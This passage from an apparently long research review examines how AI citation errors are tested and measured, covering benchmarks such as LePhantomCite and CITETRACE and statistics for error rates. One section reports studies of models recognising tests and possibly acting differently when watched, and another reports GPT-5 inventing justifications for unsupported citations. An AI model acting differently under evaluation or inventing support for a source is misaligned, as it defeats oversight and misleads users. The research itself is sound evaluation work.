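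Shah and colleagues also credited a model with catching an error only if it gave the right reason. A strict black-box design would not score reasons, but scoring them stops a model from getting credit for a lucky objection.

Even carefully matched test items can differ in ways that reveal the answer. As a further control, the researchers included standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. They found after the test that replacements repeat much of the old standard's summary, while updates do not. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, the typical similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for updates, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model could therefore have done well by treating any close resemblance as a replacement. Researchers should compare the length, wording and date of supporting and non-supporting items before the test.

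### Scoring the answers

The *false support rate* is the share of non-supporting items on which the system states the claim and cites the document for it. The *missed support rate* is the share of supporting items on which it does not state the claim. Researchers need both, since a system that always answers "the source does not settle this" has a false support rate of zero but a missed support rate of 100%. As in forensic studies, they should also publish how often the system gave each answer for each correct answer, because the two rates leave out some errors, such as a confident "no" based on the tram document, which is false support for the opposite claim.

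A useless system can score high on accuracy if most of the test citations are unsupported. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 citation pairs, of which 18.4% were supported. A model that rejected every pair would have been right 81.6% of the time. For this reason, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports separate rates for supported and unsupported citations.

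Results also need to be separate for each type of error, and some types require more than one document:

- For misattribution, the system gets several similar documents, only one of which contains the claim.
- For an unsuitable source, it gets two documents with the same answer, such as a current official page and an old blog post.
- For missing evidence, a second document limits or contradicts the first.
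- For wrongly combined sources, two reports define the same term differently.

An average over all error types depends on how many items of each type the researchers include. Even the ranking of systems can change with the definition of an error. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check references, includes four types of error in which the cited work exists but its description is wrong, for example because the reference names the wrong conference. Leaving out those four types changed the rank of 12 of 20 checkers. Counting flags on those types as false alarms changed the rank of 16 and put a different checker first.

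Testers should run each item several times in new sessions, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Repetition also shows whether a second attempt would catch an error, as a second fingerprint examiner often would, or whether the same documents mislead the system every time.

### When a system recognizes the test

Firearms examiners in Houston seemed to answer "inconclusive" more often when they recognized a test, and AI models may also behave differently when they recognize one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. If one record of each kind is drawn at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates the test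 as more test-like 89% of the time. The weakest models do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider this unprompted, or whether doing so changes their behavior. They give reasons to expect errors in both directions, since a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or carelessly because a simulation has no real consequences.

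Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. The same paper notes, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

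This research mostly concerns safety, so the effect on citations is unknown. A model that suspects a test might open more pages than usual, which would make the error rate look too low. It might also choose "the source does not settle this" more often, which would lower false support and raise missed support.

To reduce the risk that the system recognizes the test, researchers can hide test items among ordinary questions, perhaps one in every hundred. The items should copy the wording of real users and the layout of real documents. The standing instructions must allow the answer "the source does not settle this" for every question, because allowing it only for test items would give the test away. The researchers must also keep the answers from reaching real users, because the test documents contain invented facts.

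The method of Li and colleagues can then show how well the items are hidden. A model sorts the sessions into tests and ordinary work, and a score near 50% means it can't tell them apart. Both sets of sessions should come from the same system, because about 11% of the variation in Li and colleagues' scores for real sessions depended on which model had produced them. To measure how knowing about the test affects answers, testers can openly label a random half of the items as a test and compare the error rates of the two halves.

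### How much the results prove

An error rate from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of items. If a system makes errors on a share *r* of *n* independent items, the usual 95% confidence interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With 12 cases of false support among 300 non-supporting items, *r* is 4% and the interval runs from 1.8% to 6.2%. The Wilson interval, which uses a more complicated formula but works better for low rates, runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

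The usual formula breaks down if there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the system were certainly perfect. The *rule of three* is a simple replacement. If the true error rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

r = 3 / n

If a system makes no errors on 300 items, we can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error. These numbers apply to each type of error separately, so a perfect score on 30 items with changed dates is compatible with an error rate of 10% on such items.

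The rule helps interpret very good results. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks scientific papers, the citation checker flagged every reference that the researchers had changed to point to the wrong paper, and none of the untouched ones, in all three repetitions. If there had been 20 changed references, the true miss rate could still be about 14%. The repetitions wouldn't increase the sample to 60, because they test the same references.

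Claims in the same answer aren't independent either. If a system misreads one document, it may write five wrong claims from it. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 13.1% of the citations from Claude Sonnet misrepresented their source, and its answers had 12.7 citations on average. If errors occurred at random and every answer had that many citations, about 83% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 62.9%, which is consistent with errors clustering in some answers. It doesn't prove clustering, because the figure would also be lower if the number of citations varied between answers or the researchers couldn't retrieve some sources.

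The *design effect* shows how much information clustering removes:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same answer, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the claims in an answer are always all correct or all wrong. With 100 answers of 10 claims each and *ρ* = 0.2, *D* is 2.8. The 1,000 claims contain as much information as about 357 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

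Researchers can avoid estimating *ρ* by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviewers' comments on 82 scientific papers. Its confidence intervals come from recalculating the result on 10,000 random samples, each made up of 82 whole papers drawn with repeats allowed. A test of citations could resample whole answers in the same way, or whole families of items if several items are versions of one document.

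Resampling can't measure uncertainty when the sample contains no errors, because every resample also contains none. The researcher should instead apply the rule of three to answers. If 100 answers contain no errors, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of answers with an error. Applying it to the 1,000 claims in those answers would give a bound of 0.3% of claims, which is too optimistic if errors cluster within answers.

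### LePhantomCite, a test of checkers

Test items with fixed answers are mostly easy to score. Ordinary questions have no answer key, so a checker has to judge the system's citations, and the checker needs to be tested too.

LePhantomCite, which Liu and colleagues at Princeton University released in May 2026, tests checkers on legal citations. It has 1,300 short texts. One thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI writing was common, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court decided. The researchers checked these against the Westlaw legal database and found only 42 correct.

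They ran five models on 390 of the texts. GPT-5 did best when it could search the web, look up cases in CourtListener (a free database of court opinions) and read the opinions it found. The table shows its recall, the share of errors it flagged.

| Category | How the error arose | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The researchers changed the volume, publication or page so that no such case exists | 100% |
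| Mismatched case name | They replaced the name or the reference with that of another real case | 97.1% |
| Wrong page reference | They changed the page within the right case, for example from 514 to 511 | 18.2% |
| Misquote | A model replaced one or two words with synonyms | 82.6% |
| Misrepresented content | A model changed what the case supposedly held, or misstated it in the first place | 84.0% |

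About 258 of the 416 misrepresentations in the full dataset come from the statements written by language models. Each of those statements has only one claim and one citation, so the 84.0% may be too high for ordinary briefs, where a checker must also work out which claim belongs to which citation.

GPT-5's overall recall was 82.8%, and its F1 score was 60.5%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of flags that are correct:

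F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers calculated all three figures from passages of text. A flagged passage counted as correct if it contained a planted error or was part of one. Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.605 × 0.828 / (1.656 − 0.605)

or about 48%, which agrees with the 47.6% in the paper. More than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were not errors according to the key.

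The overall recall also looks slightly too high. The percentages for the five categories fit totals of 31, 68, 55, 46 and 131 errors. With those totals, GPT-5 found 255 of 331 errors, or 77%. The scoring rule probably explains the difference, because it counts two flags on the same error as two successes. It also counts flags on some doubtful passages as successes, although the error total excludes those passages. The other four models' overall recall is also higher than their category results imply.

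Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post about the study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, attributes the poor result on page references to missing information, not the model's ability. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so GPT-5 could not determine where a page began or ended.

### Newer models and wrong pages

*Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and shows that access to the cited page is only part of the problem. Each model received the page's text, so it did not need to find the page. The table gives results for four of the versions. The false alarm rate is the share of correct citations that a model flagged.

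| Model | Wrong pages caught, court opinions | False alarms, court opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-5 caught far more wrong pages in this test than in LePhantomCite. This suggests that the missing page numbers in LePhantomCite mattered, although the two tests used different items. GPT-5 still accepted many pages that did not support the claim. All four models caught at least 97% of citations to an entirely different case.

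In one item, a brief quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", and the altered citation leads to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar. GPT-5 invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses. When a missed item contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught those errors, so a checker should run one before using a model.

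The models caught more wrong pages, but also raised more false alarms, when new instructions told them to check the specific page and look for the quoted words. The study concludes that the models became more likely to flag any page, without getting better at telling wrong pages from correct ones, though this isn't true of every model. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 54.0% of wrong pages to 77.3%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, both rates rose by about seven percentage points.

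In the study by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, more expensive models were not clearly better at judging whether a source supports a claim. The confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped, although one model cost about 50 times as much per decision as the cheapest. This overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, because all eight judged the same claim-source pairs, and comparing their judgments pair by pair could reveal a difference that the separate intervals don't show.

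### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If a checker's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the error rate that it reports. Let *p* be the true share of citations that do not support their claims, and *q* the share that the checker flags. *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of unsupported citations that it flags, which is the same as recall. *Specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of supported citations that it does not flag. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

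q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges and credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a checker flags 240 of 1,000 citations, so *q* is 0.24. If it is as accurate as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort was at detecting wrong pages in briefs, *Se* is 0.82 and *Sp* is 0.856. Then *p* is 0.096 / 0.676, or about 14%. About 116 of the 240 flags are correct and about 124 are false alarms. The checker also misses about 26 unsupported citations.

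The result depends heavily on where the two rates come from. With the same model's rates for court opinions (0.598 and 0.869), the same 240 flags imply that 23% of the citations are unsupported. If all the errors in the briefs were citations to entirely different cases, which the model catches 99.4% of the time, the estimate would be 11%. Researchers therefore can't apply a checker's rates from a published test to other text, and need a hand-labeled sample of the same system's citations.

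The size of that sample also matters. If people have labeled *n₁* unsupported and *n₀* supported citations, and the checker has judged *n* others, the standard error of *p* is approximately

SE = √[ q(1 − q)/n + p²Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)²Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations labeled by hand, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from about 4.5% to 24%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most citations are supported and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Labeling 1,000 supported citations would narrow the interval to about 9–19%, while labeling 1,000 unsupported ones instead would hardly change it. The formula assumes independent citations, so clustering within answers makes the real interval wider.

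*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is small. At zero, the checker flags supported and unsupported citations at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. The correction also gives an impossible, negative error rate when the checker flags a smaller share of citations than its false alarm rate predicts. No formula can recover an error rate from a checker that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a model reported no defects in a batch in which people confirmed 23.

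Another method starts from the human labels. Suppose people check a random sample of the citations and find 12% unsupported, while the checker flags 22% of that sample and 24% of the full set. The full set seems slightly worse than the sample, so the researcher adds the two-point difference to the 12% and estimates that 14% of all the citations are unsupported. A refinement, PPI++, adds only part of the difference, depending on how closely the checker agrees with people. Neither version needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the sample must be drawn at random from the same set of answers.

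### Errors in the answer key

Measuring sensitivity and specificity accurately requires accurate labels. Planting errors gives researchers a label for every item, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. In one misquote in LePhantomCite, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions", an odd phrase that a model might notice without opening the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* also tried using a model to write errors, but the model often changed text that belonged to other citations. The study changed page numbers instead, which leaves the prose intact, but the new page may also support the claim. A simple safeguard is to run the checker without the sources. If it still separates good citations from bad ones, the items contain clues that reveal their labels.

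Natural errors avoid this problem but need more human work. *AtomCite* (2026), which describes a checker for page references in long documents, had two people label natural errors without seeing any automatic verdicts. Under the original automatic labels, a checker that read only the extracted text had seemed better than one that looked at images of the pages, but the human labels reversed that order. AtomCite's own system caught 97.3–98.6% of the errors that both people confirmed, and every error it missed involved a claim with partial support. These rates may overstate the system's performance, because the researchers excluded items the two people disagreed on, which are probably the hardest.

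Items assumed to be clean can also contain errors. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real typing errors in the original briefs and corrected the key. This improved the key but gave GPT-5 a small advantage, because real errors flagged only by another model would still count against that model. It would be fairer to review every system's unexpected flags.

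People also disagree about support. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, three legal analysts labeled 23 citations from each of the two datasets, and their labels matched the answer key 84–88% of the time. If every mismatch were a mistake in the key, even a perfect checker would appear wrong on 12–16% of items. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the disputed items, and set a rule for doubtful cases. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical answers, tells its judge that in a true toss-up it should choose the label that gives the claim less credit. Compared with the opposite rule, using this rule in the answer key gives a lenient checker more false-support errors and a strict checker fewer missed-support errors.

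The people who settle disputes should not know what the models decided. In the study by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, six models labeled each pair, and a human then reviewed their decisions and confirmed all 870 unanimous ones. The models may have been right every time, but the reviewer, like the examiners who confirmed the identification of Brandon Mayfield, knew the earlier conclusion and could have been influenced by it.

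Some sources are inaccessible to both people and models. Seo and colleagues could retrieve the source for only 63.2% of citation pairs, and forums blocked their program especially often. If 10% of the retrievable citations in such a study were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported citations could be anywhere from about 6%, if all the inaccessible sources supported their claims, to 43%, if none did. Checkers can also wrongly conclude that a source doesn't exist because they can't access it. Partly for this reason, automatic verification in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. LePhantomCite's test texts contained 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of them, and the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%.

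Incomplete records can cause the opposite error. Shah and colleagues gave models the summaries of an old internet standard and its replacement, along with a record that wrongly listed the old one as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations without the record but only one with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. When warned that the record was incomplete, both models caught most of the outdated citations they had missed because of it, but they also went back to wrongly flagging standards that were still in force.

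## How often real citations fail in current systems

In spring 2026, about three in ten citations in AI answers led to a page that did not support the claim, according to a study of 761,495 citation pairs that Seo and colleagues published in May 2026. The rate in their dataset, CITETRACE, ranged from 12% to 45% depending on the model, and part of that range may come from how the researchers extracted the claims.

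The researchers took 400 question titles from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for a total of 11,200. They chose communities such as law, personal finance, medicine and home improvement, where good answers need expertise, companies have a commercial interest, and people make real decisions. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Each model used its provider's search tool, and the prompt did not mention citations. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citation pairs, and the researchers could score 60% of them.

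Each pair received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- *Fidelity* is how well the cited page supports the claim.
- *Suitability* is whether this type of source is credible on this subject. A personal blog scores 1 on medicine, while a forum scores 5 on programming, because programmers test each other's answers there.
- *Purpose* is whether the page's aim fits the question. An advertisement scores 1 if the user wants a fact.

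A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judged fidelity directly. For the other two scores, it only labeled the question and the page, and a fixed table converted those labels into scores.

Fidelity failures affected 30.6% of citations, suitability failures 27.1% and purpose failures 5.1%. Purpose failures were rare partly because 73% of the cited pages existed simply to inform. Suitability failures were more common for medical, legal and financial pages (38.3%), where mistakes have serious consequences, than for other pages (21.1%). The published overlaps between the three failures imply that about 53% of citations failed at least one test.

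### Claims that are not on the page

The fidelity scale has five levels. Two of its labels, "misattributed" and "fabricated", mean something different in the nine classes of error, so the last column gives the closest equivalent.

| Level | Meaning | Share of citations | Closest class of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | None |
| 4, amplified | The claim is broader or more certain than the page | 7.1% | Overstated certainty or dropped qualifier |
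| 3, contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% | Reversed direction |
| 2, misattributed | The page has related content, but about something else | 6.1% | Other misinterpretation |
| 1, fabricated | The main claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Invented content or misattribution |

The 30.6% covers only the two lowest levels. Under the stricter definition of support used here, amplified and contradicted claims fail too, which brings the total to 38.8%. Claims absent from the page make up 63% of that total.

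Claims that are absent from the cited source are easier to catch than distorted ones, because a checker only has to see that no passage resembles the claim, whereas noticing a dropped qualifier takes careful reading. The two errors also need different fixes. If the claim never came from the page, a model that reads more carefully won't help, and the developer has to find out where the claim came from.

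CITETRACE doesn't show where a model got details that the cited page lacks, because the judge saw only that page. In one example, Grok 4.1 Fast described the layers of an image-recognition network called YOLO and cited an online tutorial. The details are correct and appear in the network's original 2016 paper, but not in the tutorial. The model may have learned them in training or retrieved them from another page.

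The judge's instructions may also make partial distortions look rarer than they are. They told the model to judge the main claim, treat additional details as secondary, and choose "supported" if a change was only cosmetic. A claim missing a small but important qualifier could easily be marked "supported".

Some of the "fabricated" labels are also doubtful. GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge found no such claim on the page, and Seo and colleagues confirmed this by searching the text for "99.4%" and three other phrases. But the page lists 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which means about 99.4% of infected people did not die. If simple arithmetic counts as support, the page supports the figure. The rest of GPT-5's sentence, which calls death alone a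 "trivially narrow" standard, is its own comment.

To test the judge, three people labeled 200 citations, and the judge's fidelity label matched the majority's for 90.5% of them. That is good agreement, but the researchers selected the sample by label and heavily overrepresented the rare levels, so 90.5% isn't the judge's accuracy on the full dataset. Even if only one in 20 "supported" labels were wrong, the share of unsupported citations would be three percentage points higher. The judge was a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, already old by the time of the study. The researchers say that another judge might give different absolute rates, and they put more weight on comparisons between models.

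### Faithful models and suitable sources

The models that reported their sources most faithfully tended to choose weaker sources. The table shows failure rates on both tests and the share of each model's citations that went to official institutions and to blogs or social media.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Official sources | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
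| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
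| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

There is little evidence that this is a trade-off, as Seo and colleagues call it. Anthropic, Perplexity and Google have almost the same rate of suitability failures (30.5–31.4%), although their fidelity failures range from 12.9% to 31.9%. The pattern comes mainly from OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, xAI, and nothing in the data shows that a system couldn't do well on both tests. One possible explanation for the pattern is that official pages often contain tables and technical language, so a model has to calculate or rephrase, and a weak judge then fails to recognize the claim. The Covid-19 example fits this explanation, which nobody has tested.

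The providers also return citations in different formats, which may have affected the comparison. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers scored the last two sentences before each citation marker. The first sentence may be unrelated to the citation, which could make these providers look worse. For Anthropic, the paper lists the "cited_text" field as the citation unit. Anthropic's documentation says this field holds an excerpt from the source, not the model's own sentence. If the researchers scored the excerpt, they were comparing the page with itself, and Anthropic's low failure rate is little evidence that its citations are accurate. It is unclear whether they did, because the paper elsewhere describes the scored text as part of the answer, but its example from Claude Haiku 4.5, about exercise after donating blood, repeats the cited fitness blog almost word for word.

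Models from the same provider had similar results. To measure this, the researchers divided the variation in average scores between models into a part between providers and a part within them. For fidelity, the sums of squares are 152,431 and 20,222, so the share between providers is

152,431 / (152,431 + 20,222) = 88%

For suitability and purpose it is about 96%. The abstract describes these figures as shares of "citation-quality variance", but they are shares of only the differences between models. The researchers estimate that the choice of model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in fidelity between individual citations, and 4% of the variation in suitability. Most of the variation is between citations from the same model.

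The researchers attribute the differences between providers largely to search systems, since models from one provider share a search tool. But those models also share a developer and a citation format, and the study can't separate these causes. The search tool doesn't fully explain differences in fidelity, because Perplexity's two models share one and still differ by 16 points. The better one reasons before answering and cites fewer pages, but reasoning made no such difference for Grok.

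All these figures describe models available in early April 2026, and Seo and colleagues warn that the rankings could reverse within a quarter. Singha Roy and colleagues' study of smoothing covers a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scores whole conclusions, so it doesn't show whether the failure rate for individual citations has changed.

### From single citations to whole answers

A reader usually sees a whole answer, and one with many citations has more chances to contain a bad one. If a share *p* of citations fail, independently of each other, and every answer has *n* citations, the share of answers with at least one failure is

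P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1 − 0.869^12.7 gives the 83% mentioned earlier, but the actual share is 62.9%. The same gap appears for all ten models, six of which are in the table.

| Model | Citations per answer | Citations that fail on fidelity | Answers with a failure, if independent | Answers with a failure, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 50% | 35.6% |
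| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 83% | 62.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 74% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 92% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 99% | 91.8% |

Clustered errors or differences in the number of citations per answer could explain the gap. Suppose half of Sonnet's answers had 3 citations and half had 22, for an average of 12.5. With independent errors, 34% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones would contain a failure, or about 65% overall. Such an extreme spread could produce nearly the whole gap without any clustering. The researchers have released the label for each citation, so anyone could settle this by calculating *P* for each answer from its number of citations and averaging the results.

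The failures are concentrated in fewer answers than the simple formula predicts. Sonnet averaged 1.7 failed citations per answer (13.1% of 12.7), but only 62.9% of answers had any, so those answers averaged about 2.6 each. A reader who finds one bad citation has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about as often per citation as Sonnet but had a much lower failure rate per answer, mostly because it cited less. A developer could lower the rate per answer by removing citations, but the reader would then have fewer claims to check and no better evidence. The share of answers with at least one of the three kinds of failure ranged from 71.3% for Haiku to 96.1% for Grok with reasoning.

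### Pages that do not open

The researchers retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, then removed some pairs for other reasons, such as claims that consisted only of code. The fidelity failure rate for all 1.27 million pairs could therefore be anywhere from 18%, if every unscored pair passed, to 58%, if every one failed.

Seo and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs, which are often unsuitable sources, blocked their program most often. But about a quarter of the citations they couldn't retrieve were to PDFs and similar files, many of which they acknowledge were official documents and research papers. Leaving these out makes the sources look less suitable than they are. There is no clear reason to expect fidelity to be worse for the missing pages.

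A page may fail to open because it blocks automated visitors, has gone offline or never existed. In a paper from April 2026, Rao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to try to distinguish the last two cases. They tested the addresses that ten models, most released in 2025, gave when answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses didn't open, and 3.0% to 13.3% had apparently never existed.

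Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of nonexistent addresses. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents cite nonexistent addresses more often than ordinary search models do (10.7% against 4.8%), but Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses, so that average mostly reflects Gemini's rate.

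The distinction between dead and nonexistent pages isn't exact. If an archive never saved a real page, that page looks invented, which raises the estimate of nonexistent pages. The answers also date from 2025, so some pages may have worked when the model cited them and disappeared before the check.

The same paper reports a larger test of 168,021 addresses from the search results that providers' systems returned for three models. The share of dead addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't citation error rates, because the models didn't necessarily cite every address.

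Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave those three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The true final rates are somewhat higher because the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses. In a check of 600 unclassified addresses from the earlier, larger test, 11% were dead. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

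In CITETRACE, from spring 2026, 14–16% of citations from Google's two models led to unreachable pages, compared with 2–5% for the other eight models. Google's links pass through a redirect that had to be resolved first, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had gone offline in June 2025. The assessment was an excellent source, but a reader following the link could not have checked the claim.

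### Answers about the news

Journalists have tested AI answers about the news, a field whose sources they know well. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to put questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

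DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 31% is close to CITETRACE's 30.6% only by coincidence. The journalists scored whole answers rather than individual citations, and counted missing attributions as well as wrong ones. An answer with ten citations and one serious error counts once in the broadcasters' figure, while CITETRACE would record one failure in ten. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names prevents the journalists from favoring one assistant over another, but they could still judge AI answers harshly in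 general.

It is hard to tell whether AI answers about news are improving. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of answers. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since then, but caution that results from many publishers are not directly comparable with the BBC's first study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in its coverage of an EBU event. In a different kind of follow-up, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgment.

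### How often people make the same errors

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. In a July 2025 meta-analysis of medical writing, Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations from 1984 to 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of citations (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%) misreport the source or have a related fault, and that 8.0% (6.4–10.0%) have major errors, in which the source usually doesn't support the claim at all.

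Individual studies vary far more than these intervals suggest. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from 2% to 26% for major errors. Part of the variation comes from how studies count. Many checked each reference once, although papers often cite the same reference several times, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations in 22 of the studies. Major errors averaged 6.1% in the studies that needed this adjustment and 10.5% in the others.

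The adjustment also explains why the error rate appears to have fallen. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported a total error rate of 25.4%, but the new method gives 17.0% for the same 28 studies. The researchers found no sign that accuracy had changed over four decades.

Major errors are the closest match to CITETRACE's fidelity failures, although they also include some claims that the source contradicts. Adding contradicted claims raises CITETRACE's rate from 30.6% to 31.7%, about four times the human rate. The other categories match less well. A typical minor error is a slightly wrong number, which CITETRACE's judge might accept as a secondary detail. Medical researchers also count citing a review article for somebody else's finding as a fault, while CITETRACE accepts any page that contains the claim. The meta-analysis has no equivalent of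 the suitability score.

The "four times" figure is therefore a rough comparison, and it doesn't hold for every model. The two Claude models, at 12–13%, fall well within the range of the human studies, if the researchers extracted the models' claims correctly. The tasks also differ. Medical authors write about their own field, choose their sources over months and go through peer review, while the AI models answered questions from 28 fields in one attempt. People checked the medical authors' citations, while GPT-4o mini checked those of the AI models.

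Stack Exchange answers may be a fairer baseline, because people there have answered many of the same questions and often link to sources. Researchers could extract the claims and links from those answers, mix them with the AI citations and have the same checkers score both without knowing who wrote them.

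## Whether requiring sources removes errors or changes their kind

The failure rates for real citations can't test the shift hypothesis by themselves, because they don't show how many errors the same systems would make if they didn't have to cite anything.

### Three ways the errors could change

A test of the hypothesis has to add up every kind of error, with each faulty claim counted once, under its main error:

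E = F + I + M + O

Here *E* is the total number of faulty claims, *F* is the number that cite a fabricated source, *I* is the number that attribute invented content to a real source, and *M* is the number that misinterpret a source. *O* is the number of other faulty claims, such as misattributions and false claims without a citation.

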